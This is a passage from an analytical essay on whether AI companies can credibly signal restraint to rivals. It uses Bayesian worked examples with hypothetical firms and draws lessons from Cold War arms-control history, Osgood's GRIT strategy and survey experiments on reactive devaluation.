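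The delay is better evidence than a press release, because a company interested only in revenue would have been less willing to give up the chance to launch first. It is hard to say how much better, since companies also delay products that aren't ready or that they can't yet afford to run, and those delays look the same to an outsider. Anthropic could also have ended the delay at any time by releasing Claude, which makes it the less reliable kind of installment cost. And the delay did not calm the race, since by the report's own account competitors were hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT.

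Regulators, as well as rivals, could be an audience for such signals. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators could use the theory to identify which signals go with robust assurances of good behaviour. A regulator can also penalize broken promises, which a rival usually can't do.

### Building trust in steps

An actor that mistrusts its rival may be afraid to send a costly signal because the signal could leave it exposed. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can overcome this obstacle and reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the theory in a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

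Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a numerical version of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states meet twice, and each time both decide whether to cooperate. If neither does, both get 0, and a state that cooperates alone gets −1. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other state. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. α multiplies the payoffs at the first meeting, so a small α means little is at stake in that meeting.

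Let t be the probability that the other state is benign. Suppose that benign states cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones don't, and that each state trusts the other at the second meeting only if it cooperated at the first. A benign state can then expect these totals:

- α(3t − 1) + 2t if it cooperates at the first meeting
- αt if it doesn't

When t is below 1/2, cooperating is better if α is less than 2t / (1 − 2t). A hostile state can pretend to be benign at the first meeting in order to exploit its partner at the second, or it can exploit its partner at once:

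- α(2t − 1) + 2t if it pretends
- 2αt if it exploits its partner at once

It will reveal itself at once if α is more than 2t, so the first meeting separates benign from hostile states if α lies between 2t and 2t / (1 − 2t). That range is 0.5 to 1 when t is 0.25, and 0.2 to 0.25 when t is 0.1.

A first step of the right size always exists, however low the initial trust. Mistrustful states need to start smaller, and they have less room for error. Two AI companies in a similar position might begin with a pause of a few weeks, then agree to a longer one if both kept to it.

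Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first round had intermediate stakes. But they cooperated considerably less often than the model predicts, and even the most credible signals left them uncertain about each other. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, whereas in Kydd's theory players can overcome it by choosing a smaller first step.

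### The Soviet concessions of 1987 to 1990

Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who set out to convince the West that his country was no longer a threat. On 8 December 1987, Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which both sides destroyed their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The historians Gassert, Geiger and Wentker regard the treaty as a decisive step towards the end of the Cold War. But it was not a unilateral pledge, because both sides gave up missiles and could inspect each other. The treaty also left the Soviet army in Europe intact.

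Gorbachev's next steps were harder to reconcile with hostile intentions. Soviet troops withdrew from Afghanistan between May 1988 and February 1989. On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, asking for nothing in return. The cuts included six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. In 1989 he allowed the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany as a member of NATO.

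In Kydd's account, these concessions changed Western beliefs because an expansionist Soviet Union would have been much less willing to make them. Tank divisions in East Germany would have led any attack on Western Europe, so a state planning one would lose a great deal by withdrawing them. A state concerned only with its own security could still deter an invasion with nuclear weapons. The concessions also grew over time, so Western governments could watch Gorbachev carry out one before deciding how to respond to the next. This gave them more evidence than they had when Washington dismissed his earlier halt to nuclear testing as propaganda.

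Beliefs changed gradually. In January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations, President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over. He suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance. Scholars still disagree about how much the two sides trusted each other even later. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust. *The End of the Cold War*, a book chapter on the years from 1985 to 1990, asks whether each side was confident that the other's intentions were benign.

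The Soviet Union's economic troubles made its army cuts weaker evidence of good intentions, because a hostile government that was running out of money might have made them too. The West could still relax somewhat, because a tank division is less dangerous once it has been withdrawn, whatever the reason. Likewise, an AI model that is never trained is less dangerous, whatever the developer's motive.

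### Costs of the wrong size

Quek's results suggest that a small cost may be no better than none. Fearon conjectured that it could do harm, because a half-hearted gesture shows that the sender wasn't willing to make a larger one. In Quek's experiments, a cost of 2 produced slightly lower ratings than a cost of 0 for three of the four kinds, though the differences could be due to chance. A developer that delays a model by a week may have the same problem, since most of its rivals could delay that long whatever their intentions.

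A pledge that requires too large a sacrifice also deters sincere actors. Alder, with its four-month lead, might accept a pause of a few weeks to test Birch's response, but a year's pause would put it far behind if Birch kept training. Offensive realists, international relations scholars who expect states to assume the worst about each other, argue that a signal safe enough for a frightened state to send is usually also easy enough for a hostile state to fake. Kydd's model provides a theoretical answer to this argument, but the laboratory results suggest that real people find a sacrifice of the right size less reliably than the players in his model do.

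The right size for the sacrifice also depends on how much a bluffer could gain. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an aggressive state might accept large sacrifices now if it expected AI to give it overwhelming power later. Time is also a difficulty, because Gorbachev had several years to make one concession after another, while a leading AI company may be only a few months ahead of its rivals.

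### Costs the pledger would have borne anyway

Suppose Alder announces a three-month pause in training and gives up $500 million in revenue, but its new data centre won't be ready for three months anyway. An insincere Alder would also stop training and call it a sacrifice. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the pledge is little evidence of sincerity, however large the sum.

Costs that somebody else imposes have the same defect. Lang (2023) and co-authors ran four studies with 1,440 people in the United States, in which groups competed for resources in games. When participants could choose whether to send a costly signal, those who sent it were more cooperative, and groups made up of them would have won most of their contests. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned people to send the signal, because cooperative people had been more likely to choose it and sending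 it did not make anyone more cooperative.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company instead gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up revenue from everyone else. But a company that cared only about profit might also have withheld such a model, for fear of lawsuits or government action after an attack. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's general willingness to restrain itself than the lost revenue suggests.

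A rival judging a pledge needs to estimate what the pledger would have done without it. Birch could find out when Alder's data centre was due to open, whether Alder had customers waiting and whether its insurers had objected to the new model. If the data centre opened early and Alder still didn't train, that would be much better evidence than the original announcement.

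## The view that the receiver's beliefs and interests decide

The expensive pledge in the earlier example persuaded Birch to stop training partly because Birch already gave Alder a 0.4 chance of being sincere. Suppose a third company, Cedar, has less faith in Alder and starts with a prior of 0.1. As before, 90 per cent of sincere companies and 20 per cent of insincere ones would make the pledge. For Cedar, the probability that Alder is sincere becomes

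(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 0.33

This is half the trust threshold of 2/3, so Cedar keeps training while Birch stops. Only a likelihood ratio above 18 would persuade Cedar. The table shows how the same pledge affects rivals with other priors.

| Prior | Belief after the pledge | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 2/3 | Does the rival match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 18 | No |
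| 0.2 | 0.53 | 8 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 4.7 | No, narrowly |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | Already above 2/3 | Yes, even without the pledge |

The pledge only changes the behaviour of rivals whose priors lie between about 0.31 and 0.67. More suspicious rivals race anyway, and more trusting ones would have held back without it. Rivals may also differ in how many insincere companies they think would make such a pledge, and in how much they would lose if Alder deceived them. A company planning a pledge therefore needs to know who will hear it as well as how much to sacrifice.

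### When a concession counts as weakness

The political scientist Ole Holsti studied an extreme case in the 1960s. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, regarded the Soviet Union as implacably hostile. When the Soviet government made a conciliatory gesture, Dulles attributed it to weakness or called it a trick, so his opinion of the Soviet Union stayed the same. In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles thought the government wanted the men for other work, and said he would rather have them standing guard than making atomic bombs.

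Holsti called this way of thinking the inherent bad faith model. In terms of the formula, Dulles thought a hostile Soviet Union almost as likely to cut its army as a peaceful one. If he had put those chances at 85 and 90 per cent respectively, the announcement would have raised a prior probability of 0.1 that the Soviet Union was peaceful to only 0.105.

A concession to such a receiver can leave the pledger worse off. A receiver who believed that the Soviet Union made concessions because it was weak might expect more pressure to produce more of them. Likewise, a government that attributed a foreign laboratory's pause to a shortage of chips might tighten its export controls.

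A suspicious receiver is inconsistent if it treats both a pledge and silence as signs of bad faith, whatever the sender intends. Before Alder decides whether to make the expensive pledge, Birch expects it with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Birch's belief will rise to 0.75 if Alder makes the pledge and fall to about 0.08 if it doesn't. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.4, which is where Birch started. This must hold for anyone who reasons consistently, so a receiver that would have treated Alder's silence as a sign of bad faith must treat the pledge as some sign of good faith.

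Dulles was an extreme case of a common tendency. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, which also affect what they notice. He called theories dangerous but also necessary, because nobody can interpret events without them.

Jervis also suggested that people more easily preserve an established image when contrary information reaches them bit by bit than when it comes all at once. This is a problem for Kydd's advice that mistrustful states should begin with small steps. Several small pledges can add up to strong evidence to a rival that follows the formula, but Cedar's belief won't change if it finds an excuse to ignore each one as it arrives.

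### The same proposal under different names

*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger introduced the idea in 1988. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her co-authors asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. They told some that the plan came from President Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and others that it came from Gorbachev.

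Everyone judged the same plan. Of those who thought it was Reagan's, 90 per cent considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 per cent of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44 per cent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Most of the gap between the two leaders therefore came from distrust of the opponent, since attributing the plan to Reagan instead of the analysts raised the figure by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36.

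The pedestrians may have been reasoning well, however. Gorbachev knew more than they did about Soviet weapons and would presumably have preferred a plan that favoured his own side. Suppose someone starts with an 80 per cent chance that the plan is fair to the United States, or odds of 4. If she thinks Gorbachev would be five times likelier to propose the plan if it were unfair than if it were fair, learning that he proposed it lowers the odds to 4/5, a probability of 44 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, because it treats the share of people who approved as one person's degree of belief. We can't tell from the experiment whether a factor of five was reasonable in the 1980s.

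Later experiments found the same tendency in other disputes. Israelis thought less of a peace proposal by their own government when researchers told them it came from Palestinians. Hawkish Israelis, unlike doves, also considered a proposal relatively bad for their side if they believed a dovish Israeli government had made it. People may therefore react the same way to a pledge from a rival party or company in their own country, because they can distrust it much as they distrust a foreign government.

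Unlike these proposals, a unilateral pledge asks the receiver for nothing, so it has no terms that could be unfair. The receiver can still wonder what the pledger hopes to gain, and the less it likes the pledger, the more sinister the motive it is likely to suspect.

### How hawks and doves respond

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested how Americans with different outlooks interpreted the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The paper argued that people accept evidence that fits their general beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't. Standard theories, by contrast, hold that every observer should recognise how much a state gives up when it makes a concession.

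Kertzer and colleagues combined two survey experiments on members of the American public. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinions further apart. They concluded that to reassure a receiver, a sender has to know something about the receiver's outlook.

However, opinions can move apart without any bias. Suppose one person starts with a prior of 0.5 and another with 0.1, and both see a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Their beliefs rise to 0.82 and 0.33, so the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.48, although both followed the same rule. A third person who starts at 0.9 rises by less than 8 points, to just under 0.98. If the people who were already that trusting moved furthest, they and the sceptics can't have been using the same likelihood ratio. One group may have been biased, or the groups may have held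 different but defensible views about why a hostile government would sign such an agreement.

The pledger's reputation matters too. In April and May 2021, political scientists asked 4,575 American adults to imagine a crisis in 2027, in which the United States and Russia were competing in the Arctic and the Russian president announced that he was closing military bases there. Some participants read that he had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and others read that he had a reputation for preferring diplomacy. The participants then said whether the United States should close some of its own Arctic bases.

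In one version of the survey, the United States had nine bases and Russia had seven. When Russia closed one base under a hawkish president, about 30 per cent of participants wanted to close American bases in return. Under a dovish president, support was 16 points higher, and participants were 31 points more likely to say that the president wanted peace. In the other version, Russia had nine bases and the United States had seven. Participants were again 31 points more likely to say that the dovish president wanted peace, but support for closing American bases was only about 17 per cent under the hawkish president and less than 3 points higher under the dovish one.

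The table gives the share who wanted to close American bases, averaged over hawkish and dovish presidents.

| US position in the Arctic at the start | Russia closes one base | Russia closes all but two bases |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than Russia | 37% | 45% |
| Weaker than Russia | 18% | 44% |

When the United States began as the weaker side, a large Russian withdrawal more than doubled support for matching it. That withdrawal left Russia with two bases and the United States with seven, so the United States could close some of its own without falling behind. This suggests that a weak rival needs a concession large enough to protect it, whatever it thinks of the pledger's motives. A lagging AI company might likewise respond more to a pause long enough for it to catch up than to a shorter pause by a company it trusts.

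Gestures that required a greater sacrifice did not significantly reduce the hawk's disadvantage in either version. Other research has found that hawks have an advantage with their own public, which assumes that a leader who usually dislikes diplomacy must have a good reason to try it. A chief executive known for urging speed might similarly find it easier to persuade investors to accept a slowdown and harder to convince rivals, though these studies concerned only political leaders.

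*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on how Americans interpret other states' actions, found a more general asymmetry. Participants took mobilising even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but they did not see removing even a large part as conciliatory. In the Arctic surveys, by contrast, larger withdrawals did increase support for a response. But people can favour a response because a withdrawal makes them safer, without changing their minds about the other side's intentions.

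It is reasonable to give hostile acts more weight, because a hostile state can gain by posing as friendly, while a friendly state seldom gains by posing as hostile. Suppose 90 per cent of friendly states and 50 per cent of hostile ones would withdraw troops in a dispute, and the rest would mobilise. Friendly states are then only 1.8 times as likely as hostile ones to withdraw, but hostile states are 5 times as likely as friendly ones to mobilise, so a mobilisation is stronger evidence of a state's intentions.

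Fear of being deceived should raise Cedar's trust threshold but not change its estimate of Alder's sincerity. If Cedar lowers that estimate because a mistake would be damaging, and then also demands a higher probability before it stops, it has counted the same danger twice.

### When disbelief is convenient

A receiver may also believe a pledge but publicly call it false. Suppose Birch is in a prisoner's dilemma with Alder and is privately almost certain that Alder has stopped training. Birch will still keep training. If it admits that Alder is sincere, its employees, customers and government may ask why it hasn't stopped too. It can avoid the question by calling the pledge a publicity stunt.

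Birch would say the same if it really thought Alder was bluffing, so outsiders can't tell from its statement whether it believed the pledge. Critics in 2026 also accused AI companies of regulatory capture (seeking rules that suit one company and burden the others). That charge calls for the same caution, because a competitor could make it sincerely or to avoid following suit.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The proposal put pressure on the receiver much as a unilateral pledge would, although it required others to disarm too. Reagan wrote in his diary that it was at least powerful propaganda and that his government would find a refusal hard to explain. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University, show that the proposal surprised the administration and divided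 it for more than a month. Reagan's reply in February addressed only the first part of the plan.

Records like these let historians compare what a government said in public with what its officials told one another. If officials privately thought an offer was genuine while their spokesmen called it a trick, the government professed disbelief because it was convenient. Private records can also show that doubts were real. Later accounts suggest that some Soviet officials sincerely doubted the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

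The comparison has limits even when the records are available. Officials also write memoranda to win arguments with colleagues, so a private document may be as tactical as a speech. A divided administration also has no single belief to discover. *Hypotheses on Misperception* similarly notes that states are not individuals and that findings from psychology apply to organisations only with great care. People can also persuade themselves of whatever suits them. Birch's managers might sincerely write in private that Alder is bluffing, though they would have believed Alder if the pledge had not threatened their plans.

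Private records about AI companies may not become public for years, if ever, but a company's plans can reveal its beliefs sooner. If Birch hires extra sales staff because it expects Alder to have nothing new to sell until summer, it evidently thinks the pause is real, whatever it tells reporters. Outsiders can also ask people who have the same information and less reason to distort it. A large customer choosing between Alder and Birch, for example, loses money if it misjudges the pause in either direction. If such customers plan for a real pause while every competitor calls it a stunt, the competitors' disbelief probably reflects their interests.

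The Arctic surveys offer some evidence that people's interests don't always distort their beliefs. Participants who thought their country was the weaker side were much less willing to respond, but they distinguished between the hawk's sincerity and the dove's as sharply as other participants did. However, participants had no business to protect or voters to satisfy, so they could more easily admit that a rival seemed sincere and still refuse to follow it.

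### When suspicion is sound

Theorists of costly signals can accept most of this, because their formula already includes the receiver's prior. A low prior may also be the right one. If companies kept only two of their last ten promises of this kind, 0.2 is a reasonable prior, and Cedar would be right to ignore the pledge that persuaded Birch.

Dulles's suspicion of the Soviet Union may not have been a misperception. *Hypotheses on Misperception* criticises psychological accounts of the Cold War for assuming that the Soviet Union basically accepted the existing international order, which would make American suspicion mistaken. If the Soviet Union wanted to expand, the suspicion was justified, and research on how people process information cannot settle what it wanted. According to Jervis, those who favoured deterrence and those who feared a spiral of mutual misunderstanding differed mainly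 in how they perceived Soviet intentions.

Dulles also had reasonable grounds for his view of the 1956 troop cuts. A hostile government that wanted more workers might also have cut troops, and that November the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary. But Holsti found a pattern over several years that counts against Dulles, in which apparently friendly acts left his opinion unchanged. That evidence comes largely from public statements, though, and Dulles had a reason to sound unimpressed because he was trying to hold an alliance together as secretary of state.

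None of the survey results above cleanly separates bias from sound inference. The pedestrians could learn something about the arms plan from Gorbachev's name, and a reputation for preferring force is relevant to whether a Russian president wants peace. Yoder and Haynes's laboratory games come closer to doing so, because the players knew the payoffs and still cooperated less than the theory predicts. But they may have doubted that their partners understood the game, which would have been a sensible reason for caution.

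A better test would ask each participant how likely she thinks it is that a rival is sincere, and how likely a sincere rival and an insincere one would each be to make a given concession. Suppose she answers 20 per cent, 90 per cent and 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the concession should raise her belief that the rival is sincere to about 43 per cent. If she then reports 25 per cent, her belief has risen less than her own answers imply. The researchers would have to collect these answers before she learned what the rival had done. Otherwise she could raise the 30 per cent to 80 afterwards, and her disbelief would look consistent with her answers.

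What Alder should do depends on why Cedar dismisses its pledge. If Cedar doubts Alder because Alder broke earlier promises, Alder can keep a few smaller promises first or accept a heavy penalty for breaking this one. If Cedar simply dislikes Alder, an outside body that both respect might present the plan more successfully, as the unnamed analysts did in Stillinger's experiment. If Cedar already believes Alder but says otherwise because it would lose customers by stopping, further proof of sincerity won't help, and Alder would do better to reduce what Cedar would lose by matching the pledge.

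## The case for going first without waiting to be believed

Cedar trusted Alder so little that even an expensive pledge did not persuade it to stop training. Alder could restrain itself anyway. Cedar may change its mind after watching Alder for long enough, or other companies may copy Alder for their own reasons. Alder may also think that stopping does some good even if nobody follows.

### Osgood's rules for winning over a suspicious rival

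The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued that the great powers had grown used to responding to each other's moves. If one side's new weapons led the other to build more, one side's restraint might lead the other to hold back. Osgood set out a strategy based on this idea in a 1962 book and called it GRIT, short for Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several of his rules and his description of the strategy as "an arms race in reverse".

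Before taking a step, the initiator publicly announces it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. If Alder stopped training for two weeks without explanation, Cedar might assume that Alder had run short of chips. With an announcement, Cedar knows what to look for and can check whether Alder does what it said. A 1965 essay, *Unilateral Initiatives*, recommends publicising the step, if possible, in the rival's country, where it might also influence public opinion. But Osgood did not want the rival to predict a step before it was announced, because the rival could then prepare to take advantage of it.

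Alder must then carry out the step on schedule, whether or not Cedar has responded. Osgood wanted initiators to keep doing this for a long time, even if tensions rose elsewhere. If Alder stopped as soon as Cedar seemed indifferent, Cedar would learn only that Alder's restraint depended on a quick reward.

Each announcement should explicitly invite a response but not demand one. *Unilateral Initiatives* even says that a step is genuine only if it comes with no demand for reciprocal action. A demand would turn the step into an opening bid, and Cedar might refuse to avoid looking as if it had given in. An invitation also leaves Cedar free to choose its response, such as delaying a product launch if it can't easily stop training. Osgood compared GRIT to courtship, in which either partner may lead or follow.

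The initiator must also keep the ability to retaliate. Osgood, writing about nuclear powers, ruled out any step that would leave a country unable to answer a nuclear attack. This limits what the initiator can lose and discourages the rival from taking advantage. According to Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, a longer list of criteria that Osgood published in 1980 puts much more emphasis on protecting the initiator. For Alder, the nearest equivalent would be to keep its engineers and computers ready to resume training at once.

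If the rival reciprocates, the initiator takes a larger step; otherwise, it continues with small ones. The initiator therefore takes greater risks only as it gains evidence that the rival will cooperate.

These rules can help overcome a very low prior. Suppose a sincere company would carry out each small step with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6. Each completed step then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Cedar needed a ratio above 18 before it would match Alder's restraint. Seven steps would give 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, just short of that, and eight would give about 25.6.

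However, the steps would have to be independent evidence, and eight stops during the same chip shortage would not be. Another of Osgood's rules was that initiators should vary their steps, using science, trade and culture as well as disarmament. Alder might stop training for two weeks, then delay a launch, then open its test results to a competitor. Cedar would find it harder to attribute all of these to one selfish motive.

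### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of GRIT in a series of experiments. In one, 96 people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a simulated player. The simulated player cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next block, it either continued as before or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. In the last block, it always cooperated. Participants made their choices before, after or at the same time as the simulated player.

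As Lindskold predicted, people cooperated more under GRIT from the second block onwards, even if they chose last and could safely exploit the other player. The second block alone is not strong evidence for Osgood's rules, because people may have responded to the extra cooperation and ignored the announcements. The last block is a better comparison because the simulated player then treated everyone the same way, and only its earlier conduct differed.

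Another experiment examined whether conciliation works better after retaliation. An opponent first responded to participants' penalties with no retaliation, equal retaliation, or a penalty of 5 or 20 points, then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had received equal retaliation cooperated more at first than those who had received 5 or 20 points, but the difference faded. The researchers suspected this was because the opponent did not retaliate when participants exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that an initiator must first show its strength.

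In a later study, 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma with six levels of cooperation instead of two. Some played against GRIT and others against a mixture of GRIT and tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. Adding tit-for-tat brought no advantage. Someone using GRIT may therefore not need to match every move, although the players in this study were not risking a company or a country.

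### GRIT between the great powers

Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked for the same pattern in relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China since 1948. They used databases that score reported events as more or less cooperative or hostile. They then used vector autoregression to estimate how each country's behaviour towards the others depended on what all three had done before. They also traced six cooperative initiatives, including President Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985.

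They found that the three powers did reciprocate, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they described each country's behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine.

An initiator has a reason to persist if the other side acts partly out of routine. Suppose Birch's restraint each month equals 60 per cent of its own restraint in the previous month, plus 20 per cent of Alder's restraint in the current month. The table shows how Birch responds if Alder holds back by 10 points for one month only, and if Alder does so every month.

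| Month | Birch's restraint if Alder acts once | Birch's restraint if Alder continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

After one month, Alder would see a response of only 2 points and might conclude that the policy had failed. If it kept the policy in place, the response would approach 5 points.

Goldstein and Freeman also compared strategies by simulation and found that the most effective was a progressive form of GRIT, in which the initiator becomes steadily more cooperative. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, did not find this surprising, and the example above shows why. If the rival always returns a fixed share of what it receives, a more generous initiator always gets more back. A real rival might instead return less once it realised that the concessions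 would keep coming. A high level of cooperation also does not necessarily leave the initiator better off. In the table, Alder gives 10 points a month and gets back at most 5.

Goldstein (1995), in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, examined payoffs with a formal model based on the earlier findings. The model covers several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and implies that even partial reciprocity is surprisingly effective at creating the conditions for cooperation if the players care enough about the future.

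Schneider and colleagues tested whether unilateral initiatives explain the change in Soviet policy at the end of the Cold War. They used 504 months of data from 1948 to 1989 and measured Soviet net cooperation towards the United States, which is the weighted total of cooperative acts minus the weighted total of hostile ones. Net cooperation rose abruptly when Gorbachev took power and stayed higher. His major unilateral steps had no significant additional effect in the months he announced them.

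This result counts against GRIT less than it seems to. Osgood expected one side's initiatives to change the other side's behaviour, whereas Schneider and colleagues tested whether Soviet initiatives changed the Soviet Union's own behaviour. They also acknowledged that their data may give too little weight to tacit bargaining. Their figures do show limited reciprocity. Over the whole period, each extra point of American cooperation went with about a quarter of a point more Soviet cooperation in the same month, though a same-month correlation can't show who moved first.

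The statistics therefore give more support to Osgood's premise, that rivals respond to each other, than to his strategy. Historians more often judge the strategy by individual cases, above all President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

### The race to the top

Unlike GRIT, which is meant to change a rival's beliefs, leading by example can work even if those beliefs stay the same. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which market-like forces push AI companies to copy one another's responsible practices. He stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

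Amodei describes several ways a practice can spread. If a company publishes a new safety technique, others can use it. If it publishes a detailed analysis of the risks, the public can oversee the whole industry better. Recruits can tell the companies they turned down about a practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because many people contribute to it without coordinating, and he thinks observers underestimate it for that reason.

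Competition for staff is more likely to spread inexpensive practices than long halts in training. Suppose that publishing safety tests would cost Birch $2 million a year, and that Birch loses four engineers a year to Alder because it doesn't publish them. If replacing each engineer costs $1 million, Birch will start to publish. But Birch would accept a pause in training that cost $500 million only if it were losing more than 500 engineers by not pausing.

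Recruits can also judge only what they can see, so Birch might publish its tests but make them easier to pass. If the engineers who care most about safety all join Alder, the engineers left at Birch may put less pressure on its managers.

The main objection is that a company with enough influence to set an example also speeds up the race. A leader's success shows competitors what is possible and gives them more to lose by being behind, as ChatGPT's success did for Google. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension here". He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can influence others more, but that being ahead accelerates the field. He adds that a company can still have some influence without leading.

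The tension is greatest when the practice is slowing down. A company can publish its safety research and stay in front, but if it stops training, it gives up some of the lead that made others pay attention to it.

Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and he says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can check whether a rival adopted a particular practice, but they can't know how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so they have no good way to weigh the practices it spread against how much it sped up AI.

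### Restraint that nobody matches

Some campaigners for a pause think stopping would make the world safer even if no rival joined in. One of their arguments is that companies and countries behind the leader copy its models and learn from its results which ideas work. If the leader stopped, they would have to discover the next steps for themselves.

This adds to the delay from a lone pause. If Birch worked at 80 per cent of its usual speed without Alder's results to imitate, it would take five months instead of four to reach the level at which Alder stopped. The argument is much weaker once Birch has caught up, because Birch is then making the discoveries itself.

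Opponents reply that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. A country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead at the most dangerous stage, when its systems are about to surpass human abilities. If it pauses early, it uses up that lead for little benefit and has less time to slow down later. Opponents accept that a pause would leave followers with less to copy, but they still expect the gap to close.

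Campaigners answer that the follower might also feel less need to hurry, or might overtake the leader and gain a large enough lead that it could be careful. They suggest that Americans imagine a credible pause by China and ask how many of its benefits would also follow from a US pause. The comparison is fair but limited, because an American who trusts the United States more than China to handle advanced AI would not value the two pauses equally.

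A halt might also alarm governments. They hear many warnings about AI, often from companies that continue to build it. If a leading company gave up a large part of its value by stopping, officials would have to ask what it knew. That could lead to regulation or a treaty even if every competitor kept training at first.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next generation of models is extremely dangerous. It believes that a company which had found such a danger would stop with probability 0.5, and that a company which had not would stop with probability 0.05. If the company stops, the government should raise its estimate to

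(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

The result depends heavily on the 0.05. If officials think companies often stop because they are short of money or want regulation, the halt will alarm them less.

Critics of the idea therefore say that a company that stops should explain why by publishing evidence that would frighten other specialists. It could ask independent evaluators to confirm that its safety methods had failed, and show the results to its competitors and then to legislators. But it would have to leave out details that might help someone else build the dangerous system, which would make its case harder to check.

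Other supporters of a pause regard restraint as a duty. They think it is wrong to advance a dangerous technology even if others are doing so. A company that accepts this doesn't need to know its trust threshold, because its decision to stop doesn't depend on what its rivals will do.

Amodei founded Anthropic on a different view of responsibility. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. On this view, whether a company should stop depends on what would happen afterward. Someone who believes in the duty asks whether the company itself is doing something wrong, and so could agree with Amodei on every forecast and still disagree about whether to stop.

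The two views differ less if a company concludes that it can't build AI safely at all. Amodei writes that he believes safe development is possible, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't make this conditional on what rivals do.

A reputation for acting from duty has mixed effects. If Birch knew that Alder would not resume training for profit, it would find Alder's pledge easier to believe. In an assurance game that would help persuade Birch to stop, but in a prisoner's dilemma Birch would race without fear of retaliation. The reputation would also make a halt weaker evidence of danger. If officials thought that Alder would stop on principle with probability 0.4 even without finding a new danger, a halt would raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent. Alder would then have to rely on its published evidence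 to convince them.

### Steps small enough to survive exploitation

A rival may take any of these steps as a sign of weakness, as Dulles did with Soviet concessions. Birch might train faster if it thought Alder was running out of money.

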